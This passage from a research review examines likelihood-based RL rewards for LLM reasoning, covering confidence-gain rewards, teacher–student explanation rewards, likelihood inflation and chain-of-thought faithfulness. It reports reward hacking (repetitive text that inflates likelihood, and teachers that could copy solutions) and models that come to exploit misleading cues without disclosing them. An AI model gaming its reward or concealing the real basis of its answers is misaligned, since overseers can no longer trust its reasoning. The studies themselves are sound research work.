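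The confidence gain of such reasoning must be close to zero. The model's confidence in the reference answer rose because training taught it to predict the proofs directly. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the reasoning has become more useful, unless the researcher also measures the same model's confidence without the reasoning.

That second measurement can change during training too. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that training a model to reason before answering also improves the answers it gives without reasoning first, largely because its reasoning habits carry over. The gain may then fall even if the written reasoning is as good as before.

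Kwiatkowski and colleagues can only partly explain why the reasoning shrank. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the correct answer to the same question, so the reward initially favoured short reasoning. The length dipped and then recovered on MATH, but it did not recover on the long answers. Penalties for short reasoning preserved its length but made predictions worse. The researchers also note that another group trained for about ten times as long with a related reward and eventually did better than training without reasoning, so the result may partly reflect limited training.

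Their version of the average-probability reward had no cut-off at zero. RLPR's cut-off might keep responses from shrinking as much, because it gives all responses the same reward when none scores higher than using no reasoning. RLPR's responses grew longer during training, but it used different models and questions.

### When the writer has the answer

In RLPR, the model writes its reasoning without seeing the reference answer, so it has to work out the answer itself. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, instead gave a "teacher" model both the problem and its solution. The teacher wrote an explanation, and its reward depended on the log-probability that a "student" model then assigned to the solution.

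Cetin and colleagues recognised that a teacher could raise this reward by repeating the solution in its explanation. They therefore subtracted a penalty for text that was much less predictable to the student, given only the problem and the explanation so far, than to the teacher. The penalty would be larger for a solution that appears without any preparation than for one that follows from earlier steps.

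They then trained new students on the explanations and tested them on other problems without giving them explanations. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5 percent on three difficult benchmarks, compared with 46.6 percent for students trained on edited reasoning from much larger models. This result is better evidence of usefulness than a high reward, because copied solutions would not have helped on new problems. It is not evidence of faithfulness, because the teacher was given the solutions and its explanations could not describe how it would have found them itself.

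*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a large rise in confidence as a warning sign. One model rewrites a question to help another solve it, and loses reward if the rewrite raises a judge model's confidence in the correct answer too much. This discourages the first model from inserting the answer into the question. But the penalty could also apply to an unusually good clarification, because that would raise the judge's confidence too.

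### Likelihood inflation

In a related experiment, models earned reward for the probability of their own text. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with extra constraints, such as including exactly five numbers, and used a program to check the constraints. In one version, a response that passed at least one check also earned a bonus for having a high probability under a frozen copy of the original model, given only the request.

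| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average log-likelihood per token | Quality (1 to 10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.50 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | −5.91 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraint reward and likelihood bonus | −0.68 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

The bonus produced long, repetitive responses, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Training on the constraints alone had already lowered quality to 2.16, so the bonus does not account for most of the fall in quality. Yoon and colleagues got better quality, 4.01, by giving a fixed bonus only within a range of likelihoods and no reward at all above it.

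They call the problem likelihood inflation. The confidence gain rewards the probability of a fixed reference answer, so the problem does not transfer to it directly. Repeating a phrase makes the next repetition more predictable but need not make the reference answer more likely.

### Whether the reasoning becomes more faithful

The experiments with RLPR and with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' rewards measured accuracy, probabilities and length, but not faithfulness. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on faithfulness in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, though they rewarded correct answers instead of likelihood. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after.

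To measure causal importance, the researchers cut the reasoning off at each token and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is near zero if the answer is effectively fixed before the reasoning starts. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer with and without the question.

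Training improved accuracy overall, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The probability reward has the same average as a reward for correct answers, so training on it seems likely to give similar results, although RLPR's cut-off and filter could change them.

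Even high causal importance would show only that the answer depends on the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the text reports what influenced the answer. It inserts wrong hints into problems and records how often the model's answer follows the hint and how often its reasoning mentions it. Running this test before and after training on likelihood would show whether a model had learned to conceal its reasons while its reward rose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on correct answers came to exploit a misleading cue more often but did not become more likely to mention it.

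Researchers can also reward faithfulness directly, but the effect on accuracy has varied. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency, which improved both without lowering accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a combined reward for faithfulness and correctness rose during training, but its correctness part stagnated. The two papers define their faithfulness rewards differently and use different models and tasks, so the effect on accuracy may depend on which property the reward measures.
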